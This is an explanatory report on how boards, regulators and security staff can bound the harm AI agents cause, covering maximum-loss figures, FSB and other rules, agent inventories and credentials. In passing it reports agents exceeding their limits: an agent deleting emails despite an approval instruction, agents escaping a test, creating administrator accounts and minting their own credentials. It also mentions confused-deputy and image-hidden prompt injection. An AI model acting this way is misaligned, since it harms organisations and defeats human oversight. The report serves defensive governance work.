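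Some of the published questions invite this kind of answer. If a director asks what controls are in place, as AICD's guide suggests, managers can list them accurately without mentioning how much the agent could still lose. Bernhardt similarly complains about reports that measure activity, such as the number of queries a system handled, when boards need to know what the system's actions changed in the organisation.

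The helpful answer gives two amounts because the smaller one, £15,000, depends on the bank's £5,000 daily cap. A two-day delay can touch three calendar days, so the agent could reach the cap three times. The board can check each assumption, for example by asking who at the bank could change the cap, or what happens if one of the two people who can stop the agent is on holiday.

To undo a loss, a company has to know exactly what the agent did. In another article for NACD, *Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow*, Magee (2026) wants companies to be able to reconstruct every transaction an agent makes. Without records of those transactions, the accounts team would have trouble even listing the payments it wanted back.

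In guidance about hackers, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, suggests that boards ask whether the company could still detect and respond to attacks that took hours instead of days. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so directors could usefully ask whether the company could detect and respond to harm that its own agents cause in seconds.

Part of the test in the table failed, which showed the company that cancelling the credentials leaves scheduled payments in place. £15,000 is therefore too low until someone finds a way to cancel those payments as well. The company could have described the same test by saying "We test our controls regularly", but that would have hidden the problem.

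### From an answer to a decision

Suppose the company has fixed the problem with scheduled payments, and its board has said it will accept a loss of up to £50,000 from a single failure in the accounts department. The £15,000 maximum is well within that, so if the directors trust the cap, they can accept the risk and record why.

If board members don't trust the bank's cap, the relevant figure is £400,000, eight times the loss they said they would accept. They could then require a second limit that doesn't depend on the first, such as paying suppliers from a separate account that never holds more than £40,000. If the cap failed and the agent emptied that account, the loss would still be within their risk appetite. This works only if the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically from the main one.

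The company could also keep the higher figure and insure against losses above £50,000. Touhill's list for boards includes checking whether their policies cover harm an AI system does to people outside the company. But insurance pays out only after the loss, and it can't undo the disclosure of 3,000 suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

If the board's appetite for that sort of disclosure is close to zero, it should refuse at least the email tool. Without it, the agent can't leak information by that route but can still pay invoices, and a clerk can send the emails.

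Many boards will prefer to start small and expand. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *On the 2026 Board Agenda* (2026) recommends deploying agents in stages, partly so that companies gain experience of operating them. This is sensible, but a good record at a low cap shows only how often things go wrong under that cap. OpenClaw behaved well for weeks on Summer Yue's small test inbox before it deleted emails from her main one. A board that raises the daily cap from £5,000 to £50,000 after six months without incident has still multiplied the maximum loss by ten.

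These comparisons work only if the board states its risk appetite as a figure. "A low appetite for operational risk" could mean accepting a loss of £15,000 or, in a large enough company, £400,000. The board also has to say whether its limit applies to each agent or to all of them together. If each of the six agents that can move money or delete records could cause at most £15,000 of harm, every one would be within a £50,000 limit, but a fault they shared could cost £90,000.

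### How many boards get such answers?

Surveys show that boards now talk about AI more, but give only indirect evidence of what directors hear. *The Board's Quarterly AI Question Set* (Sneider, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 772 directors and senior executives by the consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects. Only 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting, with a share of 63% among organisations with high returns from AI and 13% among those with low returns. Frequent discussion may have improved the returns, but boards also tend to spend more time on projects that are going well.

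Sneider also cites figures from the accountancy firm EY on the 100 largest American companies. The share that mentioned AI when describing their board's oversight of risk rose from 16% to 48% in a year, while only 12% disclosed that their directors had received any education about AI. Companies chose what to disclose, so some boards may know more about AI than these figures show.

The Human Technology Institute surveyed 419 Australian directors, executives and other decision-makers in late 2025. Of these, 32.5% said their organisation had at least one use for agents. The chief executive was named by 52.9% as primarily responsible for making AI safe and lawful, and the board by 21.8%. AICD's *Directors Brace for Rising Costs, AI Risk and Global Volatility* (2026) reports that in another survey, of more than 800 directors, over half said AI was advancing faster than their organisation's ability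 to govern it.

UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which only about 30% of organisations had reached meaningful maturity in governing AI agents. Consultancies sell help with governance, so they have some interest in finding that most companies need it. "Maturity" could also mean having policies and committees, and a company can have both without knowing how much an agent could lose. None of these percentages shows how many boards have seen a figure for the maximum harm even one agent could cause.

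### Do directors know enough to ask?

One objection is that directors can't oversee what they don't understand. Lawyers at Alston & Bird argue in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* that most companies lack directors fluent enough in AI. Martin Dowdall, a lawyer quoted in CeFPro Connect's *Banks Face New Risks as Agentic AI Powers Toward 2026 Launch* (2025), doubts that the average banker understands what AI systems take into account. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry call it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand, while the FCA contends that its expectations are reasonable.

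AICD's guide says directors need to understand enough to ask the right questions but don't have to be experts. This argument is stronger for maximum harm than for most questions about AI. Few directors could judge whether a model reasons well, but the most harm the accounts agent can do depends on a bank's cap, an account balance and a staff rota, which are things directors have read about throughout their careers.

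The reply is weaker when it comes to the assumptions. OpenAI's containment failed at a shared store of software packages, and few directors would have thought to ask about that beforehand. A board needs someone with technical skill who doesn't answer to the agent's owner to look for such assumptions. AICD's guide suggests training directors, recruiting new ones with the right experience or setting up an advisory committee of experts, though it warns against relying too much on outsiders.

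Some directors already use AI to help them read their board papers, and the telecoms company Telstra has built an agent to help its board do so. In a 2026 judgment quoted in AICD's guide, the Australian judge Michael Lee saw nothing inherently wrong with such help but warned against directors quietly coming to rely on computer-generated summaries. The danger with a maximum-harm estimate is that a summary keeps the £15,000 but drops the condition "if the bank's daily cap holds".

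Others object that these questions draw directors into management. A board that set the daily cap for each of 41 agents would be doing the head of accounts' job, probably badly, and would then find it awkward to criticise the results. The board can avoid most of this by deciding how much the company may lose and leaving managers to stay within that limit. Managers would approve any agent whose maximum harm is below a threshold set by the board, say £20,000. They would bring the board only the agents above the threshold, those whose harm has no limit, and the combined maximum for agents that could fail together.

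## What do regulators ask, and which of it is binding?

A retailer's board can decide for itself how much an agent may lose, but a bank's board also has to satisfy supervisors, who can inspect the bank, fine it and order it to change how it works. Supervisors now publish a good deal about agents, but most of it is advice. Most of the rules they can enforce predate agents and don't mention them.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) produced the text that comes closest to addressing maximum harm. In 2017 and 2024, it assessed how AI might affect financial stability. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's 2026 consultation as the first step in turning that work into operational guidance. The FSB published a draft on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and issued the final text on 15 October.

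### The FSB's advice on agents

The Financial Stability Board's draft acknowledges that people can't watch every decision in real time once a firm has many agents. Staff may not know that an agent has strayed or may be unable to intervene in time, and some of its actions may be irreversible. Much of the draft's advice therefore concerns limits that a firm sets before the agent starts work.

A board can prohibit a whole category of use, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. The firm then defines which actions each agent may never take and which need a person's approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the scope a person originally set. The FSB also suggests restricting an agent's contact with outside data, systems and other agents until the firm is confident that the agent can deal with them safely.

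The FSB wants firms to give each agent its own documented identifier. If an accounts agent logs in as the clerk who set it up, the payment system's records will show only that the clerk made a payment, and cancelling the agent's access will also lock out the clerk.

For agents that handle money, especially customers' money, the draft suggests three measures. A firm can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It can keep the agent off the payment system, so that a person has to carry out each payment. It can also keep a record of the agent's transactions that auditors can follow.

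The FSB lets the firm set the value in its first suggestion, but a threshold for single payments doesn't limit their total. If the accounts agent has £400,000 in its account and needs approval only for payments over £1,000, and the bank applies no daily cap, the agent could empty the account in under seven hours by paying out £999 once a minute. (These figures are invented, as before.) The firm also needs a limit on the number of payments or their total, which the FSB's list doesn't include. Keeping the agent off the payment system is much safer, since it can then only propose payments, but the firm loses much of the labour saving it hoped for.

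The draft also lists several forms of human oversight, including a "kill switch", which firms already use to disable trading algorithms. The FSB uses the term for both a complete shutdown and a handover in which people take back the work in stages. The draft doesn't specify how quickly either must happen.

In its advice on cyber security, the FSB applies least privilege to agents and to any sub-agents they start to do part of their work. Otherwise, an agent with narrow permissions could get around them by passing a task to a sub-agent with wider ones. The FSB also recommends several layers of defence, in case one fails, and access controls that can change or withdraw an agent's permissions from moment to moment.

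Firms should test these defences against imagined disasters. The draft describes a library of scenarios kept by a British group of financial firms and authorities. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, a criminal uses AI agents to get past a bank's internal controls, create staff accounts and steal through them. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts in July with no criminal involved, so a bank could usefully run the same exercise with its own agent, rather than an attacker, causing the harm.

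### What changed in October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final text. According to CNA, the FSB cited responses to its draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. It now says more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

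An approval trigger is a stated condition under which an agent must get a person's consent before acting. The draft had already suggested requiring approval for high-risk actions and large transactions. A risk-based trigger can depend on more than the amount. For the accounts agent, sensible triggers would include the first payment to a new supplier, any change to a supplier's bank details and the tenth payment within an hour. The last trigger would have interrupted the £999 payments after nine minutes.

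How well a trigger limits harm depends on where it operates. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw to wait for her approval was a kind of trigger, but it existed only as text for the model. A trigger is a hard limit if the payment system itself holds a payment until a named person releases it and the agent can't act as that person.

Too many approval triggers can make human review ineffective. If the accounts agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check properly, the clerk needs nearly seven hours a day to check them all and will soon approve requests without reading them. The Financial Stability Board's draft calls this rubber-stamping and advises firms to investigate when reviewers consistently approve whatever an agent recommends. It also suggests judging reviewers on the quality of their decisions, which gives the clerk a reason to refuse a doubtful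 payment.

The FSB calls for more human oversight, though it concedes that people can't keep up with agents. Approval triggers partly address this problem by making the agent wait for a person. The resulting delay grows with the length of the job. The Asian Banker reports that Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, has spoken of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that run by themselves for hours, though he said security concerns meant that longer-running agents weren't yet ready for corporate use. An agent that reaches a trigger overnight will do nothing until someone is awake to respond, and its owner will be tempted to remove the trigger.

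When the FSB dropped the "synthetic employees" comparison, it also dropped the advice to adapt human resources controls to agents. Parts of the comparison were useful. An employee has a manager and limited access to systems, and someone cancels her accounts when she leaves. Agents need the same controls. But much of what limits the harm an employee can do doesn't apply to an agent. An employee gets tired, worries about losing her job, and can't make a payment every second. A firm that relied on the comparison might give an agent the same permissions as the clerk it replaced, without noticing that it had removed those limits.

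### How much weight the FSB's text carries

The 12 practices in the draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are not binding. Under the FSB's charter, its decisions create no legal rights or obligations. The draft describes the practices as a menu, not intended to set an international standard. They are written in the present tense, as things that financial institutions do, and rarely use the word "must". Smaller firms may adopt only the practices relevant to them, or modify them.

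Still, a bank would be unwise to ignore the text. Freas and colleagues expect it to influence supervisory practice, particularly for firms that operate in several countries, and advise firms to compare their governance with it. National supervisors already have powers to act against a bank that manages its risks badly. If an agent empties an account and the bank had set no approval triggers, its supervisor can point out that an international body had recommended them. The bank will then need to justify their absence with more than the fact that the recommendation was optional. In the UK, the senior manager responsible might face the same argument about whether she took reasonable steps.

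The advice has less force where supervisors have chosen a lighter approach. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in July that she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking, including with AI. The headline describes her position as a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses. An agent that moves money would be hard to describe as low-risk, but a bank might try to apply that label to one that only drafts payments for a clerk to send.

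### Other advice that mentions agents

In April 2026, the US banking agencies issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a faulty model or from misusing a sound one. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. Agents are still subject to supervision because banks have a general duty to operate safely, but each bank has to work out for itself what that duty means for the accounts agent.

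FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, is more specific. Its 2026 oversight report lists agents that act without a person's approval, or beyond what their user intended, among the risks of AI. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human oversight, how to track what the agent does and how to restrict it. The report creates no new obligations, but brokers have a binding duty to supervise their business, and that duty covers an examiner's questions about how a firm supervises its agents.

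Singapore has two relevant texts. In January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI, meant for organisations of every kind. The first step is to assess an agent's risks and limit them before deployment. The authority asks organisations to consider how sensitive the agent's data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. These are most of the facts needed to work out the maximum harm an agent could cause, though the authority does not ask for that maximum.

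In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines for financial institutions on the risks of AI, including AI agents. A firm that departs from the authority's guidelines commits no offence, but the authority may take the departure into account when it judges how risky the firm is.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published an AI toolkit in May 2026. The toolkit is written for supervisors, so firms will encounter it mainly through examiners' questions.

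Cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, the UK, Canada and New Zealand have also issued joint guidance on agents. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and keep an agent's privileges narrow. Because the guidance isn't limited to finance, it is among the few official texts on agents that a retailer or a hospital could apply directly, though it isn't binding on either.

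### Binding rules that apply to agents anyway

An agent is software, and regulators have written binding rules about software for decades. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to limit system access to what approved functions need, keep records of their technology and report major incidents. It also gives a firm's management body final responsibility for technology risk. A European bank that gave its accounts agent unlimited access to its systems could therefore breach DORA, even though the act doesn't mention AI agents.

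British and Australian rules come closer to addressing maximum harm. In the UK, banks, insurers and some other financial firms must set an impact tolerance for each of their important services, such as payments. The tolerance is the most disruption the firm could tolerate, measured in time and, where useful, in other units. The firm must be able to stay within it in severe but plausible circumstances. In Australia, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) requires banks, insurers and pension funds to set similar tolerances for critical operations, including the longest disruption and the greatest data loss the firm would accept.

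These figures describe what a firm can bear, and a firm can't show that it would stay within them without some idea of the maximum harm its agents could cause. Suppose a bank's tolerance for an interruption to payments is 24 hours, and one of its agents can delete the payments database. If restoring the database takes three days, the bank has a problem complying with a binding rule. To discover this before anything goes wrong, it has to ask what the agent could do.

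But the tolerances don't cover harms that leave a service running, such as leaked bank details or a stream of fraudulent payments that the system processes normally. The words "severe but plausible" also allow a firm to exclude events it considers far-fetched. Before July 2026, many firms would have considered it far-fetched that an AI agent could break out of a test and into another company's servers.

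The EU's AI Act regulates AI directly, but its duties on human oversight apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance or select job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use them must assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

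The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include an agent that pays a printing firm's invoices, however large the account it pays from. The Act classifies systems mainly by the threat they pose to people's health, safety and rights, rather than by the risk of a company losing its own money. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

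### Does any of them ask for a figure?

None of these texts requires an organisation to calculate the largest loss an agent could cause. They call for controls that would limit the loss, or for figures that measure something else. For example, DORA lets supervisors ask firms to estimate the yearly cost of their major technology incidents, but that estimate covers losses that have already happened.

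The closest thing to a binding maximum is an American rule for stockbrokers. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The broker chooses the thresholds, but they must apply to orders in aggregate, and the broker must directly control the system that enforces them. The limits would apply to an AI agent sending orders through such a broker as they do to any other customer or program, and the broker wouldn't need to know how the agent reasons to enforce them.

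The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, over its $400 million loss in 2012. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't linked that limit to an automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so the orders kept going out. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

In 2004, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed rules that let a large bank use its own model to estimate its losses from fraud, error and failed systems in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The bank then held capital against that estimate. The committee abandoned this approach in 2017 because the models were complex and different banks' results weren't comparable. The replacement formula relies mainly on a bank's income and past losses, so the required capital doesn't change when an agent gains a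 new tool.

The accounts agent's maximum depends on facts that an examiner can check in an afternoon, such as the bank's cap. Under Basel, each bank's estimate for a very bad year depended heavily on the model it chose, because no bank has a thousand years of records. That history is therefore a weak argument against asking for a maximum when the harm is easy to count. The comparison is fairer for harm that is hard to count, such as damage to other companies, where any figure would again depend on assumptions that firms could choose to suit themselves.

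### Should the rules be stricter?

The financial industry wants the FSB's advice to remain non-binding. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and securities firms, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks. It asked the FSB to keep its approach principles-based, proportionate to the risk and technology-neutral, and particularly objected to the idea that authorities might turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that a firm takes a risk by not adopting AI.

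There are good reasons to be wary of detailed rules here, even though GFMA's members have an interest in lighter regulation. If a regulator required a person to approve every agent payment above £10,000, a large bank might need approvals many times a minute, while much smaller payments could ruin a small lender. Firms could split payments to stay under the limit. A rule about agents must also define them, and a definition written in 2024 would probably have missed much of what firms were deploying two years later.

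The first argument for stricter rules is that a "menu" lets a firm choose cheap measures, such as giving agents identifiers, and leave out expensive ones, such as keeping agents off the payment system. The Financial Stability Board repeatedly says that smaller firms may do less but doesn't set a minimum for them, and these firms often have the fewest specialists to work one out. Customers bear part of the loss when an agent leaks their details, but they have no say in which measures a firm chooses.

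In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see what AI would do, and warned that this exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for guidance for senior managers from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA has said that its existing rules cover AI. That is largely true, but those rules don't settle what a firm has to do about AI agents in particular.

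The two sides are arguing partly about different things. The objections to detailed rules are strongest when a regulator sets the limit itself, and much weaker when a rule requires each firm to set its own limit, enforce it outside the agent and show how it arrived at the amount. The SEC's rule for brokers has worked roughly like that since 2010, without the SEC deciding how much each broker can trade. A similar rule for agents that move money would require GFMA's members to have thresholds but let them choose the amounts.

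Insurers may insist on a figure for the maximum harm before regulators do. The responses that the FSB (2026) published include one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. An insurer has to state the most it will pay out under a policy, so it has a commercial reason to ask how much an agent could lose.

The table sets out the position in autumn 2026.

| Who asks | What they ask for | Of whom | Binding? | Figure required |
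|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | In the June draft: identifiers, prohibited actions, approval for large payments, a means of shutdown. Added in October: risk-based approval triggers, closer oversight of higher-risk uses | Financial firms | No | None |
| IOSCO | Supervision of how firms use AI | Securities supervisors | No | None |
| US banking agencies, model risk guidance | Nothing on agents, which are out of scope | Banks | No | None |
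| FINRA, 2026 oversight report | Monitoring, human oversight, records and restrictions for agents | US brokers | No, but the duty to supervise is | None |
| SEC, market access rule | Automatic blocks on excessive orders | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | Yes | A cap that the broker chooses |
| UK financial regulators | Important services that stay within a set tolerance; accountable senior managers | Banks, insurers and some other financial firms | Yes | Most disruption the firm could tolerate |
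| Singapore, agentic AI framework | Risks assessed and bounded before deployment | Any organisation | No | None |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines | Management of AI risk, including agents | Financial firms | No, but departures can count against a firm | None |
| APRA | Critical operations that stay within set tolerances | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | Yes | Longest disruption and greatest data loss the firm would accept |
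| EU, DORA | Restricted access, records of technology, incident reports | Financial firms | Yes | Cost of past major incidents, on request |
| EU, AI Act | Human oversight and a way to interrupt the system | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| Cyber security agencies of five countries | Low-risk tasks first, narrow privileges | Any organisation | No | None |

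## Which agents exist, and under whose identity do they act?

To work out the maximum harm an agent can cause, an organisation must know that the agent exists and which accounts it uses. Those accounts determine what the agent can do in other systems and what access staff must cancel to stop it. Security staff maintain an inventory of agents and their identities, owners, tools and permissions.

A retailer has a refund agent that chats with customers on the retailer's website and pays them back for damaged or missing goods. (The retailer, its staff and its figures are invented.) The head of customer service asked for this agent, so at least one person knows about it, but other agents may be harder to find. A buyer in the clothing department might have built one in an afternoon with a no-code product to chase late deliveries. *Securing agentic AI*, from the identity software company Okta, describes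 such agents as often invisible to the IT department.

### Finding the agents

The retailer has to search several places because no single one shows every agent. It can start with its cloud accounts, where it rents the computers that run most of its own software. The cloud provider can list every service account (an account made for software rather than a person) and its permissions. The list will include accounts used by agents the retailer's engineers built, but it won't distinguish them from the accounts of ordinary programs, such as the nightly backup.

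Software subscriptions come next. Many sales and customer service products now include agents that an administrator can switch on. These agents run on the supplier's computers and won't appear in the retailer's cloud accounts, so someone has to check each product's settings.

The buyer's agent would probably appear among the authorisation grants. When an employee lets an outside application read her email, she approves a list of permissions, and the email system records who approved what. An agent that logs in with her password leaves no such record.

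Coding agents often run on a developer's own laptop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the technical guidance security staff use, warns that this makes it hard to keep a central register of agents. Its August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, also describes how people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The retailer can search its laptops for both the agents and the keys.

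Finally, network traffic shows which machines send requests to the companies that supply AI models. This can reveal agents that the other searches missed, as long as they run on the retailer's network. The traffic alone doesn't show whether the requests come from an agent or from an employee using a chatbot, so someone still has to check whether the program sending them can change anything.

The same agent may appear in several searches under different names. The refund agent appears as a service account in the cloud provider's list and as a stream of requests in the network logs. If staff don't match the two, they will count it twice, and each record will cover only part of what it can do.

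A reliable count of unregistered agents across many companies is much harder to get. Companies that sell identity software sponsor many of the surveys, and they benefit from a high count. Respondents also can't report agents they have never found, so a firm that searched carefully may report more than a firm that never looked. The results of surveys about agents with too many permissions depend heavily on what respondents take "too many" to mean. A company can get a better figure for itself by comparing the permissions each agent has with the ones it used in the past three months.

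### From a list to an inventory

Each agent on the list needs an accountable owner with the authority to switch it off. The cloud provider's records may show who created an account, but that person may since have changed jobs, or may be an engineer who built the agent for another department and can't decide whether that department could do without it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, wants companies to record each agent's owner, access and model, and to know which logs they hold themselves. Parnes co-founded a security company, but the advice about logs is sound, because if only the supplier has them, the retailer will have to ask for them during an emergency.

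Staff then list every credential the agent can use, where it is stored and when it expires. Credentials without an expiry date cause the most trouble. *Your agentic platform doesn't need a single secret*, a post by a software practitioner, describes keys from three-year-old trials that still work, inside automated processes that nobody touches. People leave these keys active because they don't know what would break if they cancelled them.

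The inventory also has to include who may give the agent instructions. A customer has no permission to take money out of the retailer's account, but she can ask the refund agent, which has that permission. In what security staff call a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to use it for them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), raises the related problem that an agent may combine data from several sources into an answer that the person asking has no right to see.

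Some agents will have no owner, and the retailer should retire any that nobody needs. Deleting them all at once would be risky, since one might be reordering stock. Staff can more safely check when each agent was last active and ask the people who use its results whether they still need it. If someone does, that person's department can take the agent on. If nobody does, staff can suspend its credentials and wait, ideally past the end of a month or quarter, when many rarely used programs run. They can then permanently delete the credentials, including any the agent created for itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

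### Its own account, a borrowed one or a shared one

An agent's actions are easiest to investigate when it has its own account. If the refund agent changes a customer's address, the customer database records that the refund agent did it. Staff can also cancel the account without interrupting anyone else's work. But the record doesn't show who asked for the change. NIST therefore wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it.

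Many agents use a person's access instead, because it is quicker. The buyer's delivery agent might log in as the buyer. It can then do everything she can do, including approving orders, even though it only needs to read delivery dates and send reminders. If it approves an order for 9,000 raincoats, the log will show her name. She will find it hard to prove that she didn't approve the order, and an employee who did approve one could blame the agent. Disabling the login to stop the agent also locks her out.

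An agent can also borrow a user's credentials partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information while it works. NIST points out that an agent could ask for a password this way, and that the protocol warns against using the feature to request sensitive information.

DataRobot's *Your agents are using your credentials, and that is the problem* suggests finding borrowed access by looking for automated processes that use people's keys, and for logs that don't separate agents' actions from people's. DataRobot has an interest in promoting its software for building agents, but a company can make both checks without buying anything. For example, if the buyer's account logs in at three in the morning and makes 400 requests in a minute, someone or something other than the buyer is probably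 using it.

The third arrangement is an account that several programs share. The log shows which account acted but not which program, so staff have to compare the times with each program's own records. That may not settle it if two programs were active in the same second. The account also needs every permission that any of the programs needs, so each program has more permissions than its task requires. Cancelling the account stops all the programs, so staff may hesitate while they check whether the problem is serious enough, and the agent can keep acting in the meantime.

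A retailer also deals with agents that belong to other people. A customer may give her shopping agent her password and send it to ask for a refund, and the retailer will see only a customer logging in. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login methods, is in the early stages of developing agent credentials tied to the user. The retailer can't list customers' agents in its inventory, but it can note there that its refund agent may be negotiating with one.

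### The refund agent's record

The refund agent's inventory record shows that it has its own account in the retailer's systems but uses a shared account at the payment company. All the entries in the record are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide customers' refund requests and pay the ones that meet store policy |
| Owner | Joan Hartley, head of customer service |
| Identity | Its own service account |
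| Tools | Issue refund; read customer record; send email |
| Credentials | One-hour tokens for customer records and email, renewed automatically; a payment key with no expiry date |
| Payment account | Shared with nine other agents, all using the same key |
| Who may invoke it | Any customer logged in to the website; customer service staff |
| Sub-agents | None |
| Last checked | 2 November 2026 |

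If the agent sends a customer somebody else's address, the email system's log will show which agent sent it. If someone finds a run of wrong refunds, the payment company can say only that one of ten agents made them. Hartley could have the service account disabled within minutes, but the payment company doesn't know about that account and would keep accepting the shared key. To be sure the refunds stop, the retailer has to cancel the key, which also stops the other nine agents from making payments.

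A separate key for each agent would solve most of this, if the payment company allows it. The agents would still draw on the same money, so the record should continue to show that they share an account.

### Keys, tokens and short-lived identities

The refund agent's payment key is a static API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST explains that such a key doesn't prove who is using it. Any person or program with a copy can make the same requests. Static API keys also usually give access to everything the service offers, much as the root token did in the PocketOS incident.

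One alternative is OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access without giving it a password. Suppose the buyer wants her delivery agent to read her email. The agent sends her to the email system's login page, with a list of the permissions it is requesting. She logs in there and approves the list. The email system then issues a token that covers only those permissions and soon expires. The agent sends this token with each request. It usually also gets a longer-lived token, which it can exchange for a new short-lived one.

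The buyer can later withdraw her approval without changing her password, which stops the agent from renewing its access. But many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a token issued at 10:00 for one hour may still work until 11:00, even if she withdraws her approval at 10:05.

A token can also identify both the buyer and the agent acting for her, so the log can record that the agent acted on her behalf. SC Media's *Why AI agents need an identity model, not just an API key* recommends replacing static keys with such tokens, though it warns that they make credentials more complicated to manage.

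Ordinary OAuth permissions can be very broad. A permission such as "make payments" would let the refund agent refund any amount to anyone. The Rich Authorization Requests extension allows a much narrower permission, such as a £38 refund for one particular order. Another extension, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key that the agent keeps and uses to sign its requests, so a thief who copied the token from a log would also need the key.

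A second approach gives software an identity without a permanent secret. The best-known version is SPIFFE, a framework for issuing identities to workloads (running software). On each server, a program called SPIRE checks facts about the software requesting an identity, such as which machine it is on and which account started it. If these match an entry in its list, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token and renews it automatically. Microsoft's cloud has a similar service, managed identities, in which even the team that deployed the software can't see the underlying credential.

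A workload identity can prove that a request comes from the refund agent, and an OAuth token can complement this by recording whom the agent is acting for and what it may do. Neither helps much if a customer tricks the agent into paying a false claim, because the agent will then send a valid token with a bad request. Several readers raised this objection in comments on NIST's post. One argued that an agent authorised at the start of a task may later switch tools or find another route to its goal, while its identity and each authorisation remain valid.

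That is a good reason to have hard limits as well, but identities are still useful because the bank, payment company or database must identify which agent is making a request before it can apply that agent's limit. With the shared payment key, for example, the payment company can cap only the total for all ten agents.

### When an agent starts another agent

Agents can also pass work to other agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a coordinating agent divides a job among specialised agents that share its short-term memory. The retailer might let its refund agent start a sub-agent that examines photographs of damaged goods.

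The easy way to set this up is to give the sub-agent a copy of the refund agent's credentials. The sub-agent could then issue refunds as well as look at photographs, and an attacker could hide text in a picture to try to make it issue one. Both agents' actions would appear in the logs under the refund agent's identity.

It would be better for the refund agent to exchange its token for one that names both agents and lets the sub-agent read only the photographs for one order. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry this information along a chain of requests, so that each agent can reduce the authority it passes on but not increase it.

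Longer chains of agents are harder to manage. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within a single task, so a sub-agent's token may have to combine permissions from more than one of them. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, says that problems start when one agent starts a second that calls a third, and advises companies that depend on such chains to expect to do pioneering work. If the photograph agent sent pictures to an outside firm's agent, the retailer could cancel its own tokens but not any that the outside firm had issued.

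Sub-agents are hard to list individually because one may exist for only a few seconds. An inventory can instead record each kind of sub-agent, what may start it and the most authority it may receive, while the logs record individual sub-agents. Staff also need to ensure that a sub-agent's credentials expire when its task ends, unlike the leftover keys in the Hugging Face incident.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

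Booth and colleagues published their concept paper, which is largely a list of questions, in February to gather views for a project on agent identity. They ask how to revoke an agent's keys, how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to the refund agent, which does one job with three tools, but much harder to apply to a coding agent, whose next task might involve almost any part of the company's software.

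The project focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves out those from untrusted sources, such as a customer's shopping agent. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the paper drew more than 600 responses. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, told NIST that users and agents expect more detailed control than most identity systems yet provide. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting both people's and agents' tokens from theft and misuse.

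*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to try, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The refund agent's payment key fails at least two of these requirements, because it never expires and doesn't identify the agent.

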